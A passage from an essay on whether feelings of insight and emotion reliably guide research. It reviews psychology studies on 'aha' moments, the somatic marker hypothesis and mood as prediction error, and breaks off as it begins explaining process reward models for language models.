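Hedne and colleagues offer an explanation for the climbing ratings in the earlier work. Metcalfe and Wiebe's students had to be fully confident before they gave an answer, so a student who doubted her answer might have spent a minute talking herself into it, and her ratings would have risen as she did. This would also explain why ratings in the 1986 experiment climbed more often before wrong answers. Similarly, a researcher who feels closer every week may only be getting used to her own idea.

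People can also make progress on one approach and then find the answer by another. Laukkonen and Tangen (2018), in *How to Detect Insight Moments in Problem Solving Experiments*, gave 80 students verbal puzzles and collected warmth ratings and reports of insight. When the ratings had risen before a correct answer, the students still reported an insight about half the time. Laukkonen and Tangen point out that the earlier feeling of progress could have been illusory or unrelated to the solution.

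### Hunches that an answer exists

People seem to be somewhat better at judging whether there is an answer to find than how far away it is, and a researcher choosing a direction needs the first judgment, not the second. In *Intuition in the Context of Discovery* (1990), the psychologist Kenneth Bowers and colleagues showed people two sets of three words, such as "playing, credit, report" and "still, pages, music". The word "card" goes with everything in the first set, and nothing in particular links the second. People who could not find the linking word still did better than chance at picking the set that had one.

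People can have useful hunches about problems on which their warmth ratings stay flat because the two tasks require different judgments. A warmth rating is a judgment about how soon the answer will come, while Bowers's participants only had to compare two sets, knowing that one of them had an answer. A faint preference is enough to choose the right set more often than not, even if it is too weak to change a rating.

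This makes the hunch more useful for choosing between projects than for deciding whether to quit one. If such a hunch were right 60% of the time, a researcher choosing between two projects, only one of which can work, would pick the right one six times in ten instead of the five expected by chance. The biologist with the failed control has no second project to compare hers with.

### How much is an "aha" worth?

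The feeling that comes with a sudden answer is more reliable than the feeling of getting close to one. In four experiments, Salvi, Bricolo and colleagues (2016, *Insight solutions are correct more often than analytic solutions*) found that answers people attributed to insight were more accurate on average than those they worked out. Big Think's *‘A-ha!’ Moments vs. Analysis* reports accuracy of 93.7% for insight and 78.3% for analysis on problems with a 15-second limit. Ellis, Robison and Brewer (2021, *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Multiply-Constrained Problem Solving*) found the same pattern in over 400 people on three word tasks, and Hedne and colleagues found it with magic tricks.

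| Task | Correct when it came as an insight | Correct otherwise | Odds of being right, insight compared with other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15-second problems (Salvi and colleagues) | 94% | 78% | 4.1 times as high |
| Finding a word that pairs with three others (Ellis and colleagues) | 63% | 38% | 2.9 times |
| TriBond, a similar word task (Ellis and colleagues) | 38% | 19% | 2.6 times |
| LocBond, a similar word task (Ellis and colleagues) | 63% | 34% | 3.4 times |
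| Magic tricks (Hedne and colleagues) | 57% | 37% | 2.3 times |

The share of insights that are right ranges from 38% to 94%, depending on how hard the task is. Their advantage over other answers varies less. If that advantage carried over to research, which nobody has measured, an insight would roughly triple the odds that an idea is right. A kind of idea that is right 5% of the time without an "aha" would then be right about 14% of the time with one. A researcher should probably look into an idea that came with an "aha" before her others, but she should still expect it to be wrong.

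The advantage may be smaller in research. Salvi and colleagues suggest that an insight reaches consciousness only when the unconscious work is complete, while someone reasoning step by step can run out of time and submit a guess. Their participants' step-by-step answers included relatively more errors, and fewer timeouts, than their insights. So part of the advantage may come from the 15-second limit, which a biologist doesn't have. On the other hand, Laukkonen, Schooler and Tangen (2018) compare the "aha" to an expert's intuition about a chess move, a quick judgment that draws on knowledge the person can't spell out. If they are right, a scientist's insights in her own field could be more reliable than a student's insights about magic.

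Wrong answers can also feel like insights. Danek and Wiley had 70 students explain magic tricks and rate each "aha" from 0 to 100. Correct answers averaged 67 and incorrect ones 52, although nobody told the students whether they were right. But 417 of the 1,124 incorrect answers scored above the average for correct ones. Even if 60% of the 654 correct answers had scored above that average, there would be only about 390 of them, so answers rated that highly were probably wrong more often than right.

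Insights felt pleasant, sudden and certain whether they were right or wrong. The only hint of a difference was that correct insights also tended to bring relief, while false ones tended to bring surprise.

The feeling is least informative when a wrong answer is plausible. *Insight with stumpers* (Ross and Vallée-Tourangeau, 2022) used riddles that invite a convincing but incorrect answer, and found that feelings of insight were associated with how certain people were, whether or not they were correct. This is worrying for research, because researchers rarely pursue implausible ideas, so most of the wrong ideas they pursue are plausible.

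Wiley and Miller (2026), in *Aha! Ratings as Metacognitive Judgments*, studied what produces an "aha" feeling. They gave 377 students four puzzles, such as turning a triangle of coins upside down by moving three of them, and asked for the first move that came to mind. The feeling was strongest for students whose first move was already right. If it marked the moment when someone abandons a wrong approach, it should have been strongest for those who started badly and then found the answer. Wiley and Miller conclude that people infer an "aha" from cues such as the pleasure of having an answer and how easily it came. They allow that some students might have changed their approach before writing down the first move.

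### Insights that researchers produce on purpose

These studies all compare the feeling with accuracy, so they can't show whether the feeling itself makes people believe things. To test this, Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues (2020), in *The dark side of Eureka*, tried to cause the feeling with a puzzle unrelated to whether a claim was true. In an example given by Indiana Public Media (2023), participants saw "ithlium is the lightest of all metals", unscrambled the first word, and then judged whether the statement was true. People rated statements as truer when they had solved the anagram, even when the statements were false.

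*Irrelevant insights make worldviews ring true* (Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues, 2022) reports that the effect extended to claims nobody can check, such as "Free will is a powerful illusion". On a 12-point scale, people rated a claim 7.2 on average when the anagram had given them an "aha" and 6.4 when it had not, and a second sample of 1,500 gave nearly the same result. When the researchers put ten seconds between the anagram and the claim, the average rating fell from 6.9 to 6.0, about the same as when people judged the claim before seeing any anagram.

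The ten-second result is only limited comfort to researchers, even though no one commits to a project that fast. The delay separated the feeling from an unrelated claim, so it doesn't show that people also lose confidence in the idea that gave them the feeling. There is some evidence that this confidence lasts. When Hedne and colleagues offered students four possible explanations of each trick, students whose wrong answer had come as an insight picked the option closest to it 63% of the time, against 51% for other wrong answers. In *The Aha! experience is associated with a drop in the perceived difficulty* (2024), people compared their answers with the correct ones. The wrong answers they marked as correct had an average "aha" rating of 3.29, compared with 2.44 for those they marked as wrong.

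In *Eliciting false insights with semantic priming*, Grimmer, Laukkonen and colleagues (2022) produced false insights by getting people to think about a topic and then showing them anagrams that looked like a word related to it. In a follow-up, *The illusion of insight*, Grimmer, Tangen and colleagues (2023) found that detailed warnings reduced these false insights but did not prevent them.

### From puzzles to projects

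The people in these experiments worked on each problem for minutes at most, and they knew it had an answer. Researchers often don't know whether their problem has one. Metcalfe and Wiebe give the example of Euclid's fifth postulate, his assumption about parallel lines, which mathematicians long hoped to derive from his other assumptions. Generations of them were in the situation Sutskever describes, believing that something like this had to work, before it became clear in the nineteenth century that no such derivation exists.

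There is much less evidence about scientists' own insights. In 1931 the chemists Washington Platt and Ross Baker published a survey that asked scientists about their hunches. Only 7% of those who replied said their hunches were always right, and the others' estimates of how often they were right ranged from 10% to 90%. These estimates came from memory, and people remember successful hunches more easily than ones they soon dropped.

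For *When the Muses Strike* (2019), Shelly Gable, Elizabeth Hopper and Jonathan Schooler asked professional writers and physicists each day for their most creative idea. About a fifth of the ideas came when people were neither working nor thinking about the subject. Those ideas were more likely to feel like an "aha", but participants rated them no more creative or important than the ideas they had while working. Because people rated their own ideas, the ratings can't show which ideas were correct. To test that, scientists would have to write down each insight with a probability that it is correct, and someone else would have to check it years later.

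### Beauty as a guide

Physicists have trusted beauty more openly than most researchers. In 1963 Paul Dirac defended that trust with a story about Erwin Schrödinger, who had first found a wave equation for the electron that was consistent with relativity. Its predictions for hydrogen disagreed with the measurements, because physicists did not yet know that electrons have spin, so Schrödinger put it aside and published a less exact equation that agreed with them. Dirac concluded that beauty in an equation matters more than agreement with experiment. Sutskever's argument is very close to this, with a bug in place of the missing spin.

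But the equation that Schrödinger put aside was wrong for the electron, and physicists now use it for particles without spin. Dirac's own equation of 1928 is a better example. It included spin and implied that the electron had a positively charged counterpart, and Carl Anderson found that particle in 1932.

Equally attractive ideas have failed. In 1596 Johannes Kepler proposed that the five regular solids, nested inside one another, determine the spacing of the six planets known at the time. The scheme explained why there were exactly six planets, but astronomers later discovered more. In 1974 Howard Georgi and Sheldon Glashow fitted three of the four known forces into one simple mathematical structure. Their theory implied that protons decay often enough for the detectors of the 1980s to pick up, but physicists found no such decays.

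Cases like these, on both sides, don't show how reliable beauty is as evidence. For that, one would also need to know how many ugly ideas turned out to be right, and how many beautiful ones failed so early that nobody remembers them. Poincaré said that his own sudden illuminations were usually right, and that the false ones were almost always ideas that would have been elegant if true. If he was right about that, elegance helped to determine which ideas occurred to him, but he couldn't use it to tell which were true, and found that out when he tried to write the proof.

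## Do emotions work as a value function?

The feelings in those puzzle experiments lasted seconds or minutes, and each concerned a single idea. Researchers also have moods that last for days and depend on how the work as a whole is going. When Sutskever compares emotions with a value function, he means both these moods and gut reactions to a choice. His argument starts from a medical case, so readers can check it against what doctors have published.

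### The argument and its limits

Sutskever told Patel that he had once read about a man whose brain damage, from a stroke or an accident, had taken away his emotions. The man still spoke well and did fine on tests and small puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. From there the argument goes as follows:

1. The man kept his intelligence and lost his ability to decide, so emotions must contribute something to decisions that intelligence doesn't.
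2. That contribution resembles a value function. A chess player who loses a piece doesn't have to finish the game to know that something went wrong.
3. Evolution built this part of the value function into people. Most of it comes from our mammal ancestors.
4. Emotions are simple, and simple things keep working in a wide range of situations, so they still serve people well in a world very unlike the one they evolved in.
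5. This is how a learner driver can correct mistakes without an outside teacher.

He put much of this tentatively. The case suggested to him that emotions "modulate" the human value function, a weaker claim than that they are the value function. He also said that machine learning has no great analogue of emotion, because value functions aren't prominent in how companies currently train models. Researchers have since found patterns inside language models that correspond to emotions. Hunger, if it counts as an emotion, misleads people who are surrounded by food, and he called the human value function robust except in the case of addiction. He conceded that even a good value function only makes learning faster.

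The learner driver is a weaker example than it seems, because a teenager's ten hours of practice come after more than a decade of seeing, moving and judging distances, with abilities that evolution had hundreds of millions of years to prepare. Sutskever gave this reason himself. He remembers being excited about cars at five, and is fairly sure he could already recognise them well enough to drive. Teenagers may learn to drive quickly mostly because of that preparation, and not because they have a good sense of how the driving is going. Sutskever considers maths and programming better evidence that people are simply good at learning, since evolution had no time to prepare anyone for them. But nobody has shown that emotions make people good at maths, so the link between emotion and learning depends heavily on the patient.

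### A man who could solve problems but not run his life

Sutskever didn't name the patient. The best-known case that resembles his description is EVR, whom Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described in 1985 and Damasio later called Elliot. EVR was an accountant with a family and a record of prudent behaviour. When he was 35, surgery to remove a brain tumour damaged both sides of his ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the front of the brain.

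*Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex* (Schneider and Koenigs, 2017) describes how he then lost his job because he was unreliable and disorganised, and went bankrupt in an ill-advised business venture. His marriage ended, and after a short relationship with a disreputable partner he had to move in with his parents. Yet he scored normally or better on nearly all standard tests of language, intelligence, attention and planning.

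Small decisions took him a very long time. The original report, which Linquist and Bartol quote at length in *Two Myths About Somatic Markers*, doesn't mention socks, but it does say that shaving and washing his hair sometimes took up a whole day. To choose a restaurant, he discussed the seating plan, menu, atmosphere and management of each one for hours, drove to each to see how busy it was, and still couldn't pick one.

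The published case is close to the one Sutskever remembered, but it supports his argument less neatly. EVR could make decisions, but he made bad ones when he went into business and when he quickly took up with a new partner. The philosopher Giovanna Colombetti has pointed out that a person who can't choose a restaurant and a person who rushes into a partnership seem to have opposite problems. A damaged value function might explain both. If all restaurants look equally good, there is no reason to stop comparing them, and if distant consequences are ignored, a tempting venture looks like a good one.

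His answers in the laboratory are harder to fit with that explanation. One test involved a man who had killed and eaten a fellow castaway to survive, and a psychiatrist who refused to treat him for his nightmares. Asked whether the psychiatrist was right, EVR replied at once that a psychiatrist's duty is to treat patients, not to judge whether they deserve it. He answered several such questions just as quickly, and the examiners found his answers sensible. He could evaluate a situation well when it was described to him in words.

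Linquist and Bartol divide a decision into five stages: noticing that a decision is needed, thinking of options, considering the reasons for and against them, ranking them, and acting. They argue that EVR's problem was probably in the first stage or the last. He might have failed to notice when a decision was due, or thought one was due too often. Or he might have chosen a restaurant and then lacked the drive to walk in, so he started deciding again. Eslinger and Damasio had noted that when he woke up, nothing propelled him into washing, eating or going to work, as if he "forgot to remember" his goals. On this reading, his value function worked but had too little influence on what he did.

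Studies of larger groups suggest that the middle stages suffer too. Schneider and Koenigs describe patients with similar damage who took longer than healthy people to search for flats in a simulation but found fewer suitable ones, and who had trouble working out a savings plan. Their preferences were also inconsistent, in that patients who preferred X to Y and Y to Z often didn't choose X over Z. One would expect this if their estimates of value had become unreliable. But the damage differs between patients, so these studies can't establish what was wrong with EVR.

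### Did these patients stop feeling?

Damasio thought EVR's most striking symptom was his flat, unfeeling manner. Results from groups of similar patients are more mixed. Their relatives and doctors often report blunted emotion, but also irritability and little tolerance for frustration. Schneider and Koenigs review a 1996 study that found sharp drops in negative feelings, and a 2011 study that found more negative feelings in general and normal responses when researchers put patients in different moods.

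Damasio and colleagues showed patients disturbing and erotic pictures and measured their *skin conductance*, which rises when people sweat slightly from arousal. The patients showed no response when they looked in silence, but responded like everyone else when they had to describe what they saw. They could still react, but seeing the pictures wasn't enough to make them do so. Antoine Bechara and Damasio proposed in 2005 that patients of this kind still feel something when they lose money but feel little at the prospect of losing it. If so, they still respond emotionally to rewards but lack the emotion that goes with predicting them.

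In *Descartes' Error* (1994), Damasio describes a patient with ventromedial damage whose behavior complicates the example of the learner driver. Driving to the laboratory on an icy day, the patient saw another driver panic, brake and slide into a ditch, then calmly crossed the same patch by doing what one is supposed to do on ice. The next day he spent the better part of half an hour listing reasons for and against two possible dates for his next appointment. When Damasio's team suggested one, he accepted it immediately. The lack of a gut reaction helped him on the ice, where he already knew what to do, but hurt him when the options were about equally good and he only needed a reason to stop thinking.

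Even if all these patients had lost every emotion, their cases wouldn't show that estimating values depends on feelings. The operation damaged one region of the brain, and that region might do two separate jobs, producing feelings and estimating values.

### The somatic marker hypothesis

Damasio's explanation, the *somatic marker hypothesis*, is more specific than Sutskever's. When something good or bad happens, the body reacts, for instance with a racing heart, and the brain links that reaction to the situation. When a similar option comes up later, the brain brings the reaction back, either in the body or as a simulation, and this pushes the person towards the option or away from it before any careful reasoning. Linquist and Bartol give the example of a child who is scolded for running into the road after a ball. The next time a ball rolls into the road, seeing it makes her uneasy.

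A marker of this kind is very close to a learned value estimate. It has a sign and a strength, is tied to a particular situation, and comes from earlier outcomes. Suppose the biologist once lost a year to contaminated cells. She might now feel uneasy whenever a colleague offers her cells of unknown origin, and the unease would work like a lower V for projects that start with such cells.

The same comparison raises a problem for the third step of Sutskever's argument. Evolution may have given the child her dislike of being scolded, but it didn't give her the link between scolding and this road. In reinforcement learning, the dislike is part of the reward, while the link is part of the value function, which depends on the learner's experience. Evolution could hardly have supplied an estimate of how promising a half-finished study of wound healing is. Patel pointed to this problem in the interview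 when he said he wasn't sure whether to call what the brainstem supplies a value function or a reward function. Sutskever replied he finds it mysterious how evolution encoded high-level desires, such as the wish to be well thought of, since no sensor detects what is desired.

Bechara, Damasio and colleagues tested the hypothesis in 1994 with a card game, the Iowa gambling task. Players start with $2,000 and draw 100 cards, one at a time, from any of four decks. Every card wins money, and some also lose it. Nobody tells the players what the decks contain, which is as follows, based on the payoffs listed in *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?*:

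| Deck | Gain on each card | Losses in the first ten cards | Net result of ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, from $150 to $350 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | One, of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Five, of $50 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One, of $250 | +$250 |

Healthy players gradually moved to the good decks, C and D, while patients with ventromedial damage kept drawing from the bad ones. In a 1997 version, healthy players began to sweat slightly before they drew from a bad deck, but the patients didn't. *Is deck B a disadvantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* quotes Damasio's conclusion that healthy brains were "gradually learning to predict a bad outcome" before the card turned. The 1997 study also reported that healthy players started making good choices before they could explain why, which suggested that the feeling came before the knowledge.

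### What the card game can and cannot show

In 2004 Tiago Maia and James McClelland made one of the best-known objections to this conclusion, according to *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data*. The 1997 researchers had asked players only general questions about what they thought was going on. Maia and McClelland repeated the game with much more detailed questions and found that players who chose well nearly always knew which decks were better. If so, players could simply act on what they know, and the game doesn't require a feeling that comes before conscious knowledge.

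Bechara, Damasio and colleagues replied in 2005 that the somatic marker hypothesis had never required markers to be unconscious. They added that some patients worked out which decks were bad, said so, and kept drawing from them. This is a good reply to the claim that knowledge is enough to choose well, but it doesn't show that the patients chose badly because they lacked a bodily feeling.

Another objection is that the bad decks look better at first. A player who draws eight cards from deck B is $800 ahead, then loses $1,250 on the ninth. To play well, a player has to form a preference and then give it up, and people with ventromedial damage are known to have trouble with this. Fellows and Farah (2005), in *Different Underlying Impairments in Decision-making Following Ventromedial and Dorsolateral Frontal Lobe Damage*, rearranged the decks so that the losses came early and the bad decks never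 looked attractive. Patients with ventromedial damage then played as well as healthy people. Patients with damage higher up and further to the side in the frontal lobes did badly in both versions, probably because they had trouble with memory and planning.

If the patients had no sense of future consequences, rearranging the cards shouldn't have corrected their choices. Bechara and colleagues answered that patients do leave a bad deck after a loss but return to it sooner than healthy players, so they can't simply be stuck on their first preference. On either account, the patients seem to fail to keep their estimates of value up to date. The biologist would have the same problem if she kept trusting her pilot after the control failed.

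The sweating also has more than one possible interpretation. In 2002 Ian Tomb and colleagues changed the game so that the good decks had the bigger wins and losses, and players then sweated more before choosing the good decks. Sweating may therefore reflect how much is at stake rather than whether the choice is bad. Damasio's group replied that a marker can be positive as well as negative. That is consistent with their hypothesis, but it means that sweat alone can't show whether a marker favors a choice or discourages it, and a value function has to distinguish the two.

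A 2006 review by Barnaby Dunn and colleagues collected these problems and added others, including that patients may not care enough about losses to avoid them. *Emotion, rationality, and decision-making*, a later review, lists similar criticisms, including that nobody knows whether the emotion comes before or after the choice and that healthy players use very different strategies. It also reports that the hypothesis's defenders think none of these criticisms is fatal and that other kinds of evidence support them. Linquist and Bartol think part of the trouble is that the hypothesis is, by their count, at least 38 different hypotheses, which vary in which stage of a decision the markers affect, whether the markers are necessary, and whether they improve speed, accuracy or both.

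Healthy players aren't reliably good at the game either. Many prefer deck B, and *Immediate gain is long-term loss* cites a study involving Bechara in which healthy players preferred it to all three other decks. Nine wins out of ten seem to leave a good feeling that one large loss doesn't cancel. Similarly, a line of research may produce a publishable result every few months and then fail completely when another laboratory tries to repeat it. A feeling trained on frequent small successes could steer a researcher towards such work.

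The evidence that the ventromedial region matters for value is much stronger than the evidence about feelings. Schneider and Koenigs cite a study of 344 people with brain damage in which poor play in the card game was most strongly associated with damage there. In another study, healthy people who had eaten their fill of one food switched to a different one, but patients with ventromedial damage kept choosing the food they had just eaten. In a third study, patients had trouble learning which of two decks brought more reward but could learn which of two hand movements did, so the region doesn't seem to handle every kind of value.

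Researchers still dispute whether bodily feelings play any part in this. The 2025 review *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* treats the somatic marker hypothesis as a weaker version of a nineteenth-century theory that feelings come from the body, and rejects both.

### Happiness and surprise

Experiments on healthy people can measure feelings and expectations separately, which brain damage can't do. In 2014 Robb Rutledge and colleagues had people choose between sure amounts of money and gambles, and asked them every few rounds how happy they were at that moment. The following formula predicted the answers:

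happiness(t) = w₀ + w₁ Σ γᵗ⁻ʲ CRⱼ + w₂ Σ γᵗ⁻ʲ EVⱼ + w₃ Σ γᵗ⁻ʲ RPEⱼ

Each Σ sums over rounds j, from the first to the current round t. CR is the sure amount, if the person took it. EV is the average payoff of the gamble, if the person took that instead, and RPE (reward prediction error) is what the gamble paid minus that average. The weights w differ from person to person, and w₀ is the person's usual level of happiness. The factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes older rounds count for less, whereas the discount factor in a value function makes later rewards count for less.

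Suppose someone wins $10 in a gamble that could have paid $10 or $30. The average was $20, so the surprise is −10 and the round adds 20w₂ − 10w₃ to her happiness. If she wins the same $10 in a gamble that could also have lost her $10, the average was 0, the surprise is +10, and the round adds 10w₃. The second result feels better whenever w₃ is larger than w₂, which is what Rutledge and colleagues found on average. *Mood as Representation of Momentum* (Eldar, Rutledge and colleagues, 2016) reports that the result also held for 18,420 people who played a version on their phones, and that happiness depended on whether things were going better than expected, not on total earnings. In the laboratory, activity in the ventral striatum, a brain area that receives dopamine signals about prediction errors, rose and fell with the surprises and with the happiness ratings that followed.

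The players in these gambles had nothing to learn, because they could see the odds. Blain and Rutledge (2020), in *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, therefore asked 75 people to bet repeatedly on one of two racing cars. The screen showed how many points each car would earn them if it won, and that number was random. Players had to learn from experience which car was more likely to win. In one game the better car won 80% of the time throughout, and in the other the two cars swapped odds every 20 races.

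This design separates two kinds of surprise. If a player thinks her car has an 80% chance and it wins, her surprise about winning is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, whatever the prize. Her surprise about points depends on the prize, and is 40 − 32 = 8 for a prize of 40 and 10 − 8 = 2 for a prize of 10. If happiness followed the points, the bigger prize should lift it four times as much. Blain and Rutledge compared several formulas by how much of the variation in happiness each one explained:

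| What the formula used | Steady odds | Changing odds |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise about points | 38% | 39% |
| Surprise about winning | 50% | 44% |
| Surprise about winning and the estimated chance of winning | 58% | 62% |
| A plain record of recent wins and losses | 57% | 63% |

Prize size mattered a good deal when people chose a car, but it had little effect on their happiness. Blain and Rutledge conclude that happiness follows what is worth learning. Whether a car won or lost helped predict the next race, but the size of the last prize did not. Blain and Rutledge expect happiness to follow the size of rewards when people have to learn it. If this applies to research, the biologist's mood should respond more to a result that changes her view of the protein than to a windfall that teaches her nothing.

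The last row of the table weakens the title's claim, however. A plain record of wins and losses, which contains no expectations at all, explained happiness about as well as the formula with surprise in it. Simple algebra shows why. With steady odds, the average weights were 0.74 for the estimated chance P and 1.32 for the surprise, O − P, where O is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. One race therefore contributes

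0.74 P + 1.32 (O − P) = 1.32 O − 0.58 P

The two numbers on the right would be equal if happiness depended only on surprise, and the second would be 0 if it depended only on wins. The second number is 0.58, which is 44% of 1.32, so people made a little less than half of the full correction for their expectations. With changing odds, they made only about 18% of it. By this measure, momentary happiness lies between a reward and a prediction error, and it is closer to a reward when people don't have a firm expectation.

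The experiment also shows that happiness doesn't simply reflect whatever drives learning. People learned about three times as fast when the odds kept changing, as they should. But the number of past races that affected their happiness hardly changed, and seemed to be a stable trait of each person. Someone who stays upset about bad news for a week may do so whether or not the news helps predict the future.

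Studies involving money and racing cars are far removed from a career in science. The closest evidence from ordinary life in this line of research comes from William Villano and colleagues, who found in 2020 that students' emotions after an exam depended on how their grades compared with what they had expected.

### Mood as momentum and as speed

A mood lasts longer than a reaction to one event, and it affects how people see the next one. Eldar and colleagues think this is useful. For example, a few weeks of rain might make all the trees an animal feeds from bear more fruit. If the animal learned about each tree separately, it would have to be surprised by every one in turn. But if a few good surprises improve its mood, and the mood makes the next fruit seem better than it is, the animal raises its expectations faster. On this theory, mood represents the *momentum* of recent rewards, meaning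 whether things in general are getting better or worse.

A laboratory can change in the same way. If the biologist's department buys a better microscope, all her projects become more likely to work, and two good results should make her more hopeful about the third. But if the two results were luck, her good mood will make a third result that merely matches her expectations look like another good surprise, which will improve her mood further. Eldar and colleagues describe how this loop can push mood further and further up or down, and they suggest it as one cause of depression and of the mood swings of bipolar disorder.

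An experiment by Eldar and Yael Niv provides direct evidence that unrelated events distort judgment this way, at least in some people. Participants played one set of slot machines, won or lost $7 on a wheel of fortune, then played a second set that was about as good as the first. Those who described themselves as emotionally unstable later preferred the set they had played in a better mood, which was the second set for winners and the first for losers.

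The psychologists Charles Carver and Michael Scheier connected mood with progress much earlier, in *Origins and Functions of Positive and Negative Affect* (1990). In their theory, people compare how fast they are approaching a goal with how fast they think they should be. They feel good when they are moving faster than that, bad when they are slower, and neutral when the two speeds match, however far away the goal is.

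In a simple case, this is a prediction error under another name. Suppose the biologist has ten steps left, expects to finish one a week, and counts each week as a cost of 1. Her value function is then minus the number of weeks left, so V = −10. If she completes k steps this week, ten minus k remain, and her prediction error is

δ = −1 + [−(10 − k)] − (−10) = k − 1

That is her actual progress minus her expected progress. She feels neutral after one step, pleased after two, and disappointed after none. The match is exact only while she keeps expecting one step a week. If a slow week convinces her that every later step will take two weeks, V drops by far more than that week's shortfall.

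A related idea about curiosity ties feelings to knowledge rather than to goals. Trapp, Guitart-Masip and Schröger (2022), in *A link between age, affect, and predictions?*, explain that Sander Van de Cruys proposed that people feel learning progress as pleasure. They feel good, on his account, when their errors in predicting the world are falling quickly, and bad when they aren't. Trapp and colleagues warn against confusing this with the happiness in gambling experiments, because a surprise about money can be good or bad, whereas a failed prediction about what one will see is just wrong. The biologist could therefore feel both disappointment about her chances and satisfaction that the failed control finally helped her understand how the gap closes, and a single number for "mood" would hide the difference.

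### Feelings at work

Teresa Amabile and Steven Kramer have some of the best evidence from real projects. For *The Progress Principle* (2011), they collected nearly 12,000 daily diary entries from 238 people in 26 project teams at seven companies, then compared what happened on the days when people were in their best and worst moods. People made progress on 76% of the best days and had a setback on 13%. On the worst days, they made progress on 25% and had a setback on 67%.

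The same person reported both the mood and the events, so part of the link may exist because people in a good mood notice what went well. The diaries also can't show whether the progress was real, since a team could happily record a month of progress on something nobody wants. This matters for the comparison with a value function, which has to predict the final outcome.

In their data, 28% of the events that had only a minor effect on a project had a major effect on how people felt about it. This suggests that the feelings were not in proportion to what the events meant for the project. An ideal prediction error would be small for a small event. People might have been reacting to how unexpected the event was, or to something other than the project's chances, such as recognition or relief.

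Scientists' own accounts are full of emotion, though they are harder to use as evidence. For his 2002 paper *The Passionate Scientist*, the philosopher Paul Thagard counted 235 emotion words in *The Double Helix*, James Watson's memoir of discovering the structure of DNA. He argues that emotions matter at every stage of science. Interest and the wish to avoid boredom help scientists choose questions, excitement accompanies discoveries, and a sense of beauty helps them decide which theories to accept.

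Watson published the book in 1968, fifteen years after the discovery, when he already knew which of his hopes had come true. It is still evidence of what his feelings were responding to. When he and Francis Crick learned early in 1953 that their rival Linus Pauling had proposed a structure with a basic chemical mistake in it, they went to the pub and drank to his failure. Pauling's mistake hardly changed the chance that their own ideas about DNA were right, but it improved their chance of finding the structure first. A scientist's reward includes winning, so her mood can rise for reasons that have little to do with whether her idea is true.

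### Value, prediction error, reward or control?

To see what each role would require, suppose the biologist's mood is a running total of her prediction errors, with older errors counting less. After each event, her mood is 60% of its previous level plus the new error. The 60% is close to the rate in Blain and Rutledge's experiment. This assumes she corrects fully for her expectations, which the racing-car players didn't do.

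| Event | Forecast afterwards | Prediction error | Mood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot works | 0.50 | +0.30 | +0.30 |
| Control fails | 0.15 | −0.35 | −0.17 |
| She finds the bug | 0.45 | +0.30 | +0.20 |
| Replication succeeds | 1.0 (the reward itself) | +0.55 | +0.67 |

After the failed control, the biologist's mood is −0.17. A colleague who started in a neutral mood and whose forecast dropped from 0.90 to 0.73 would have the same mood. If the biologist had not found the bug and nothing else had happened for six more rounds, her forecast would have stayed at 0.15, but her mood would have faded to about −0.01 as she got used to working on a project that would probably fail. Mood of this kind is therefore a poor measure of value, because it can't show which of two projects is better or that a project has been hopeless for a long time.

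Feelings about a particular option, such as dread of a bad deck or unease about a colleague's cells, are better candidates for a value function, because they come before the outcome and concern one choice. The card game was meant to detect them, but it hasn't settled whether they guide choices or only accompany them. The patients show that people need working estimates of value to live normally, but not that feelings supply those estimates.

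The idea that emotions track prediction error has the best direct support. In several experiments, happiness rose when results beat expectations and fell when they didn't, and Carver and Scheier's theory and the diaries agree with this. The match is rough, because the racing-car data show that emotions don't fully correct for expectations.

People also treat good feelings as a reward, since they work to get them, and this can go wrong as it can in machines. A researcher who drops each project once the early excitement fades gets the pleasure of starting and avoids the disappointment at the end. If her forecasts were accurate, this would gain her nothing on average, but if new ideas always look better to her than they should, she can keep enjoying new projects without finishing any.

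Sutskever described another role later in the interview, when he called people "semi-RL agents" who pursue a reward until their emotions make them tire of it and look for another. Here emotion works as a control signal that prompts a person to press on, ease off or look elsewhere, rather than a measure of how good the project is. The patients who kept choosing a food after they had eaten their fill of it had apparently lost something like this signal. Perhaps EVR, who couldn't stop comparing restaurants or get himself out of the house, had lost it too.

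Carver and Scheier's theory explains how such a signal could work together with a forecast. Falling behind makes people feel bad, and the bad feeling prompts them to stop and forecast whether they can still succeed. If they think they can, they try harder, and if not, they give up. The theory also predicts that people who are ahead of their pace will coast, which fits less well with some of Amabile's diary data. In a 2005 analysis, she and her colleagues found that people had more creative ideas on days when they were in a good mood, and on the day or two after.

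The evidence therefore fits best with mood as a rough running total of prediction errors. Mood probably also controls effort and attention, but that role has had much less direct testing, and nobody has tested either role on research projects that last for years. These findings are compatible with Sutskever's suggestion that emotions modulate a value function. The stronger claim that emotions are a value function is not well supported.

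A machine that already has good forecasts can calculate its prediction errors by subtraction and doesn't need an emotion for that, but the subtraction isn't useful without good forecasts. When the control failed, the biologist could be disappointed by the right amount only because she already had some idea of how often projects like hers survive a failed control. She must have learned that from earlier projects, her own or other people's.

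## Can a model be trained to grade each step of the work?

A doctoral student who can't yet judge how her project is going usually has a supervisor who can. The supervisor looks at the design of an experiment or a page of analysis and says whether it is sound, long before anyone knows how the project will end. A *process reward model* does a similar job for a language model. It reads an attempt at a task and scores each step, whereas an *outcome reward model* gives one score to the whole attempt. Researchers usually build one as follows:

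1. A language model writes many attempts at a set of problems, and a program splits each attempt into steps, often at the line breaks.
2. People or programs label each step as good or bad.
3. A second model, the scorer, learns to predict the label of a step from the problem and everything written so far.
4. The researchers use the scores to pick the best of several attempts, or as rewards for training the first model.

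The scores depend on whether "good" in the second stage means a sound step or a promising position. The biologist's control was a sound step, but its result cut her estimate of success to 0.15. The script that swapped her labels was unsound from the day she wrote it, yet her project succeeded. A scorer that had learned to recognise sound steps would rate the control high and the script low, while one that had learned to recognise promising positions would give her a lower score after the control than before it.

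### Where the labels come from

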